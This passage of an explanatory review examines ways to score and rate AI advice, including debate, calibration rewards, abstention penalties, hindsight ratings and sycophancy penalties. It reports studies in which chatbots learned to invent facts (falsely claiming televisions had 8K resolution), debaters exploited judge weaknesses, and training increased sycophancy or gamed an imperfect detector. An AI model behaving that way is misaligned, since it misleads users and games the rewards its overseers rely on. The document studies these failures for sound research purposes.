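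An earlier trial on claims about COVID-19 gives debate some further support. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. Among people with mainstream views, a single advisor presenting only one side lowered it from 63.4% to 55.9%. But in the trial by Jain and colleagues, showing raters two opposing AI reports neither helped nor hurt. Neither side could reply to the other in that trial, which may explain the difference.

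Debate takes more time to read, and it may fail if developers train the debaters to win. Carro and colleagues cite work in which training with an AI judge improved accuracy on maths problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. With human judges, confidence and false precision would be obvious tactics.

### Answering first

Raters could also write down their own answer before seeing the chatbot's. Judge-advisor research suggests they would then defer less, because people without a prior estimate end up closer to the advice. The order matters, since Kämmer and colleagues describe a study in which people formed their own opinion only after seeing the advice, and then moved away from it.

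Asking people for a first answer also helps developers diagnose problems. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that it lets researchers count how often people abandon a right answer for the AI's wrong one, and how often they keep a wrong answer when the AI is right. But if a person's first answer matches the AI's, researchers can't tell whether the person relied on the AI.

The drawback of having raters commit to an answer first is that they may then favour advice that agrees with it. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of personalised AI advice, cites evidence that people trust and accept advice more readily when it fits their prior beliefs. A rater who has just written that Anna must sell by December may not welcome an answer that gives Anna until August.

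Suppose that in the crossed test, answering first halves the weights of confidence and specificity but adds a full point to whichever answer matches the rater's own. Raters who start with the right answer would then choose it over the confident, specific wrong one 79% of the time, and those who start with the wrong answer would choose the right one 33% of the time. Raters who don't answer first choose the right one 45% of the time. Under these assumptions, answering first improves the ratings if more than about a quarter of raters start with the right answer, and makes them worse on questions where nearly everyone makes the same mistake.

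Having people decide before they see the AI's advice doesn't always reduce deference. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) notes earlier findings that people follow wrong AI advice less once they have made a decision. But in the paper's own experiment, the AI explained why its choice was better than the participant's, and people followed wrong advice about as often as when they hadn't decided first. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts who had already made their own assessment still moved about halfway towards the AI's assessment (0.51 on a measure like the weight of advice).

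None of these experiments asked people to compare two chatbot answers, so the effect of answering first on preference ratings is unknown. Until someone tests it, developers have better reason to have raters answer first on factual questions that most of them can work out than on personal or political ones.

### Checking the conditions raters work in

The pathology experts relied on the AI's assessment more under time pressure, which suggests that a rater's working conditions could also change her ratings. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose an audit to check for such effects. They suspect that raters under prolonged stress come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. They have no direct evidence from preference raters, and most of what they cite about strain comes from content moderation.

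Their arithmetic shows why hiring more raters might not solve the problem. If 20% of ratings come from strained raters, and strain makes those raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer, the overall preference for that answer moves from 50% to 53%, a reward gap of 0.12 points however many raters there are. Shared conditions also make a large workforce's ratings less informative. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the ratings are about as informative as those of 48 independent people.

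Developers rarely record how raters feel, but they can use timestamps to see how long raters have worked and when they took breaks, and prompts to see how much distressing material raters have recently read. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk would check whether preferences drift with these measures after allowing for changes in topic, model and instructions. Hidden pairs from the crossed test would make any drift easier to interpret. If raters give more weight to confidence and less to correctness as a shift goes on, shorter shifts might improve the data more than stricter instructions would.

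### When the reference answer is wrong

Hidden items, the crossed test and most trials of assisted rating depend on somebody knowing the right answer, which is becoming less safe to assume. In *TheoPhysEval*, a test of theoretical physics, Chandra and colleagues (October 2026) found that models had corrected some of the human solutions.

Errors in the answer key matter more as models improve. Suppose a model is right on 98% of questions and the key on 96%, and their mistakes fall on different questions. The model's answer will differ from the key's on 6% of questions, and the key will be wrong in two thirds of those cases. A developer who trained the model on these marks would penalise correct answers more often than wrong ones, and a rater who correctly agreed with the model on a hidden item could lose her bonus.

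Developers can reduce the damage by rechecking items where the model disagrees with the key. An expert who doesn't know which answer came from the key could compare the two derivations. This takes far less work than checking every item, because only 6% are in dispute. But it misses cases where the key and the model make the same mistake, which are more likely if a similar model helped write the key.

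## Scoring advice by calibration and results

When developers know the right answers, or can wait to find out, they can check an advisor's answers against them instead of asking raters how good the advisor seems. The details of the scoring matter a great deal, because training pushes a chatbot towards whatever earns points.

### Scores that reward honest confidence

Suppose an advisor states how likely each of his answers is to be right. A simple penalty would be the distance between his stated confidence and the result, so an advisor who says 80% loses 0.2 points when he is right and 0.8 when he is wrong. This penalty encourages exaggeration, because an advisor who is right 60% of the time loses an average of 0.48 points per answer if he says 60%, but only 0.40 if he always claims to be certain.

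The Brier score, which dates from 1950, squares the distance. If the advisor's true chance of being right is $p$ and he states $q$, his average loss is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The last term disappears only if he states his true chance of being right. The advisor who is right 60% of the time now loses 0.24 by saying 60%, about 0.36 by saying 95%, and 0.40 by claiming certainty. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. Sah and colleagues found that raters without feedback tend to reward exaggeration.

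The other term, $p(1-p)$, depends on what the advisor knows. An advisor who says 60% on every question, and is right 60% of the time, is perfectly calibrated but not very useful, and loses 0.24 on average. Another might say 90% on half the questions and 30% on the other half, and be right exactly that often. The second advisor is also right 60% of the time overall but loses only 0.15 on average, because he can tell which of his answers are more likely to be right.

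Developers need a fair number of questions before they can rely on the score. On a single question, the advisor who says 95% scores better than the honest one whenever the answer is right, which is 60% of the time. After ten questions he is still ahead about 17% of the time, and after a hundred almost never.

### Credit for saying "I don't know"

Chatbots seldom give a probability with their answers. A score can still encourage them to admit ignorance if wrong answers cost something. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose stating the cost in the question itself. For example, a right answer might earn 1 point, "I don't know" 0 points, and a wrong answer −3. A model with a chance $p$ of being right then expects

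$$p - 3(1-p) = 4p - 3$$

points from answering, which is more than zero only if $p$ is above 75%. For any other threshold $t$, the penalty should be $t/(1-t)$, so a 50% threshold needs a penalty of 1 and a 90% threshold a penalty of 9.

If a test doesn't penalize wrong answers, a guess can never lose points, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that some questions have no answer that anyone could find, so more capable models won't remove the problem.

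*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up in Nature, shows how much the scoring can matter. The researchers gave four leading models of late 2025 4,326 short factual questions. They then added a check in which the model answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. The numbers of wrong answers in this table are calculated from the published scores.

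| Model | Right answers, without and with the check | Wrong answers | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 43 → 52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 5 → 28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 2 → 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 7 → 14 |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check for all four models, although it removed far more wrong answers than right ones. When the researchers told the models that they would lose 3 or 9 points for each error, every model scored below zero without the check. Each would have done better by never answering, which is a strong sign of overconfidence. All four models now have successors.

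Users rarely say how much a mistake would harm them. Anna, the condo owner, wouldn't mention in her tax question that a wrong answer would hurt her three times as much as a right one would help. A chatbot has to infer the stakes, and a test that states them doesn't measure whether the chatbot can do so.

#### What developers report

Kalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's test results, as the source for a "net score" of this type. The score adds 1 point for a right answer and subtracts 1 for a wrong one, so guessing raises the expected score when the chance of being right is above 50%. That threshold seems reasonable for trivia but much too low for a drug dose. OpenAI's published rules for its models rank a right answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one, but don't attach numbers.

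A net score is better than accuracy, but it doesn't measure calibration, because a wrong answer loses one point whether the model wrote "I think" or "definitely". The score also can't detect sycophancy if the questions don't mention what the user believes. A developer could ask each question again with a user's mistaken belief added, and publish how far the net score falls.

### Training models to know when they are wrong

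Some researchers have put the Brier score directly into training. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model give an answer and a confidence $q$, and then reward it with

$$c - (q - c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. One might worry that a model would learn to give answers it knows are wrong, with a confidence of zero, and so collect a perfect Brier score. It doesn't pay. A model that states its confidence honestly earns $p^2$ on average, so it does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

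Not every proper scoring rule has this advantage. With the logarithmic score, another common rule, a model that gives an answer with a 50% chance of being right and reports 50% confidence would earn about −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0.

Damani and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on questions that came with background paragraphs, some of which lacked the necessary facts. They compared their reward with the usual one, which is given only for right answers, and also tested the resulting models on six other sets of questions.

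| | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind of question, usual reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Same kind of question, calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Other questions, before training | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Other questions, usual reward | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Other questions, calibration reward | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The calibration reward reduced accuracy only slightly, if at all. On the questions it had trained on, the model's confidence came to match its accuracy almost exactly. On unfamiliar questions, its confidence was still off by about 21 percentage points, half as much as before training. A second model trained only to judge the first one's answers had nearly as low a calibration error (0.07 on the training questions and 0.24 on unfamiliar ones), but was worse at telling right answers from wrong ones on unfamiliar questions (AUROC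 0.58).

Related methods apply the score differently. *ConfTuner* (2025) proves that a version of the Brier score works when a model picks its confidence from a fixed list of numbers. *RL-ARC* (2026) also trains the confidence a model expresses while it is still reasoning.

Calibration training is attractive for advice people cannot check because developers can train a model on questions with known answers and then use it on questions without them. But the calibration may not carry over fully, since results were weaker on unfamiliar questions. Mistakes in the answer key are also a problem, because the model learns to predict whether its answer will match the key, even where the key is wrong.

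### Turning a number into a hedge

Most users will see an AI's confidence expressed in words rather than as a probability. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) therefore first train a model to state a confidence for each sentence that matches its own uncertainty, which they estimate by sampling several answers and measuring their agreement. Another model then rewrites the scores as hedges that suit the topic and the reader. Human evaluators preferred the resulting wording to that of the strongest rival method 96% of the time, on qualities such as naturalness and helpfulness. The evaluators were comparing ways of hedging, so the result doesn't show that people would choose a hedged answer over a plain one.

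A model can also be consistently wrong. If it gives the same wrong answer ten times out of ten, a statement of full confidence would match its own uncertainty perfectly. The puzzle-playing AI in Poelitz and colleagues' experiment made mistakes of roughly this kind. The researchers reduce the risk by also rewarding the model for correct answers and for confidence that matches its accuracy.

Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, leave the chatbot alone and edit its finished answers. Their system estimates how sure an answer will sound to readers, corrects that figure using the chatbot's record, and rewrites the answer with a hedge that conveys the corrected figure. The correction is

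$$\ln\frac{\mu'}{1-\mu'} = w \ln\frac{\mu}{1-\mu} + b$$

where $\mu$ is how sure the answer sounds, $\mu'$ is how sure it should sound, and $w$ and $b$ come from earlier answers that somebody has marked. With $w = 0.5$ and $b = 0$, an answer that sounds 90% sure becomes one that sounds 75% sure. Stanciu and Fiser's participants mostly failed to make this kind of correction for themselves.

The system improved calibration by up to 58% on the kinds of questions it had learned from. But the researchers used AI models instead of human readers to measure how sure each phrase sounds. As Yeh and colleagues stress, people disagree about what "likely" means, so one reader may take it to mean 75% and another 60%.

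### Rating in hindsight

Developers can keep using human raters but change when they rate, instead of scoring the chatbot's confidence. In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (*RLHS*; Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), raters see what following the advice led to before they judge it.

In the main experiment, a chatbot advised customers in an imaginary shop. The chatbot had a table of three products with their prices and features, which the customer could not see. For example, a customer might need a television with 8K resolution and have to ask which ones had it. A large language model played the customers and also rated the conversations by comparing them in pairs. In one version, it rated them right after the customer's decision, and in the other, it was first told how the purchase had turned out.

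The researchers scored each decision by what they call true utility:

- A customer who bought nothing scored 0.
- A customer who bought a product that didn't meet the requirement scored −1.
- A customer who bought a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so at most 1.

When the chatbot was trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while utility fell below zero. In one example, it claimed that two of the televisions on offer had 8K resolution, though none did. With hindsight ratings, both measures rose, and the chatbot told the customer that none of the televisions met the customer's needs.

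An immediate rating depends on what the rater expects to happen, and the chatbot can raise those expectations by making things up. The simulated outcome comes from a model that isn't shown the chatbot's answer, so exaggerating doesn't raise the chatbot's score.

#### When the outcome is luck or the simulation is wrong

Real outcomes depend partly on luck. Suppose good advice works out 80% of the time and bad advice 40%. If a rater saw one outcome for each and chose the advice that worked out, tossing a coin if both or neither did, they would pick the good advice 70% of the time. A confident tone was equally informative in the first section's example. But a chatbot can learn to sound confident without changing its advice, whereas it usually has to change the advice to change how it works out.

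Simulated outcomes are available immediately and put nobody at risk, but they can be wrong. Random errors do limited harm. If the simulator reversed 10% of outcomes at random, it would show success for 74% of the good advice and 42% of the bad, so the good advice would still score higher. Systematic errors are more dangerous. A simulator built on a popular misconception about back pain will show patients recovering after the wrong treatment every time, and raters will reward the chatbot for recommending it.

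The shop experiment hardly tested this weakness, because whether a television has 8K resolution can be looked up in a table. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a single query to a simulator may not capture long chains of cause and effect. A simulator could also give Anna an estimate of what the January buyer would have paid, which no real outcome will show, but nobody could check that estimate.

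### Trials that measure decisions

Liang and colleagues then tested both kinds of chatbot with 200 people. Participants received a shopping requirement, questioned the chatbot and decided whether to buy. They rated the service immediately, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met the requirement. Buyers could then keep or return the product, and the researchers counted returns as regret.

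| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after deciding (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction in hindsight (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

A developer with only the first row would have seen no reason to prefer either chatbot. This is probably the clearest demonstration that ratings can fail to reflect a large difference in the value of advice. The setup favoured this result, though, because the worse chatbot misled people about the one fact that decided their purchase, and they had no other way to find it out. The training feedback also came from a language model, so the experiment can't show that ratings from real customers would have produced the same dishonesty.

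The benefits extended only partly to other tasks. On a separate set of tests, the model trained on hindsight ratings invented fewer facts, but its sycophancy rate fell only from 68.5% to 66.7%. Training on immediate ratings raised the rate to 70.0%.

Developers could use trials like this to evaluate a new chatbot before release, randomly assigning users to the old or new version and deciding beforehand which result to measure. Random assignment matters because people who follow advice may improve for reasons unrelated to it, as the well-being trial by Luettgau and colleagues showed.

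The smaller the improvement, the more people such a trial needs. About 20 buyers per chatbot would usually be enough to detect a fall in regret as large as the one in the shop. But if the old chatbot led to a good decision 50% of the time and the new one 55%, a developer would need roughly 1,560 users of each for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Some results also take months to appear. Trials are therefore better suited to checking a finished model than to supplying the many thousands of comparisons that preference training uses.

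### A penalty for agreeing

If developers have to keep using ordinary ratings, they can try to cancel a known bias in the reward. Shapira and colleagues work out the smallest correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy. When a user has expressed a false belief, the chatbot's reward becomes

$$r - \lambda A$$

where $A$ is 1 if the answer agrees with the belief and 0 if it doesn't. The penalty is

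$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

Here $\beta$ is the optimisation strength, $m_1$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the base model's agreeing answers, and $m_0$ is the same average over its corrections. If every agreeing answer earns 0.41 points more than every correction, as in the earlier example, the penalty is 0.41. Without the penalty, training at a strength of 5 would raise the rate at which a chatbot agrees with false beliefs from 30% to 76%. With it, the rate would stay at 30%, so the original sycophancy would remain.

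Calculating a separate penalty for every question would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues also describe a single penalty for all of them. It keeps the average rate of agreement from rising, but the rate can still rise on some questions. Suppose agreeing answers lead by 0.8 points on half the questions and have no lead on the rest. At a strength of 5, a single penalty of about 0.57 would hold the average at 30%, but the chatbot would agree with false beliefs 58% of the time on the first half and 2% on the second.

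#### Detecting agreement

To apply the penalty, developers need to recognise agreement and know which beliefs are false. Without that knowledge, they would penalise the chatbot for agreeing with people who are right. Fein and colleagues had the same difficulty with the repair they attempted inside reward models.

A chatbot can agree with a false belief openly or by leaving out awkward facts, and a detector will miss some of the quieter cases. In an invented example, 27% of a chatbot's answers before training agree openly with a false belief, and another 3% agree in a way the detector misses. Agreeing earns 0.41 more reward than not agreeing, the penalty for detected agreement is also 0.41, and the optimisation strength is 5. After training, undetected agreement has risen to 19% of answers and total agreement from 30% to 42%, but detected agreement has fallen from 27% to 22%.

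Shapira and colleagues warn that optimising against an imperfect detector may exploit its errors. They analyse the penalty only in theory, but they cite work by Papadatos and Freedman (2024) in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy. That work used best-of-N selection, which picks among answers the chatbot already gives and so has less opportunity than further training to exploit the detector's errors.

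### Advice with no settled answer

When someone asks a chatbot whether to leave her job to look after her father, there is no answer key for scoring the advice. Some of the methods above work much better than others for such questions.

A Brier score can grade the predictions that advice relies on, such as a 70% chance of finding similar work within two years, but not the advice itself, such as "you should leave". Developers who scored only those predictions would get better forecasts, but the chatbot would be no better at helping someone weigh a career against a parent. Penalties for wrong answers are even less suited to advice. If a developer counted every recommendation that didn't match some expert's opinion as an error, the chatbot would learn to say "I don't know" to the people who most want to talk something through.

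Comparing a chatbot's answers with one another doesn't require an answer key. If it recommends leaving six times out of ten, it could honestly tell her that the case is close. Ten out of ten would be harder to interpret, since the model may just tend to favour family over work.

Hindsight ratings let her say a year later whether she regrets the decision. She still won't know how the other choice would have turned out, and people may come to accept whatever they chose. A randomised trial avoids these problems for groups, though not for her. Once someone has defined "doing better", the developer can test whether people who discuss such decisions with one chatbot are doing better a year later than those who used another, without knowing what any individual should have done.

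The agreement penalty should have no effect here, because she hasn't stated a false belief. If the detector wrongly classified her opinion as a false belief, training would teach the chatbot to argue with people about their own values.

### Would people accept an advisor that sometimes stays silent?

Calibrated advice helps people only if they are willing to use it. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tests how people react when an AI withholds advice. The analysis covers 455 people who each made eight decisions about matters such as credit cards and retirement savings. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their choice. They never learned whether they or the AI had been right.

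The AI advised one group on every decision. The other group read that the AI would give a recommendation only when it judged that doing so would help, and it displayed "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers counted how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on those.

| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
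|---|---|---|
| Considered themselves expert (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The difference between the two rows is statistically significant, but the small drop among non-experts is not. By a rough calculation, the effects cancel out almost exactly across the whole sample, so a developer looking only at the average would conclude that abstaining makes no difference. How people responded depended on how expert they thought they were, not on how accurate they had been on the first try.

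Abstaining seems to have kept the self-described experts from losing patience with the AI. Before it had withheld any advice, both groups of experts accepted its advice at similar rates on questions they had first answered wrongly (56.7% in the group that always got advice and 60.6% in the group that sometimes didn't). Later, the rate fell to 41.4% in the first group and rose slightly, to 67.2%, in the second. In an exploratory analysis, the experts' final answers were also more accurate relative to everyone else's when the AI sometimes abstained.

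The researchers attribute the effect to mental effort, since experts found the tasks less demanding when the AI sometimes abstained. But they estimate that this explains only about 2 of the 15 percentage points. Irritation is another possible explanation. Where the AI would have abstained, the group with constant advice was instead given a recommendation for a different option, even if they had already chosen an equally good one. Wolczynski and colleagues found no sign that people who met more disagreement accepted less advice later, but with so few experts they could easily have missed such an effect.

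The AI also abstained at random, not when it was unsure. Participants couldn't notice this because nobody told them which answers were right. Without that feedback, people might respond in much the same way to a chatbot that abstained when it was unsure, and they would be unable to tell the two apart.
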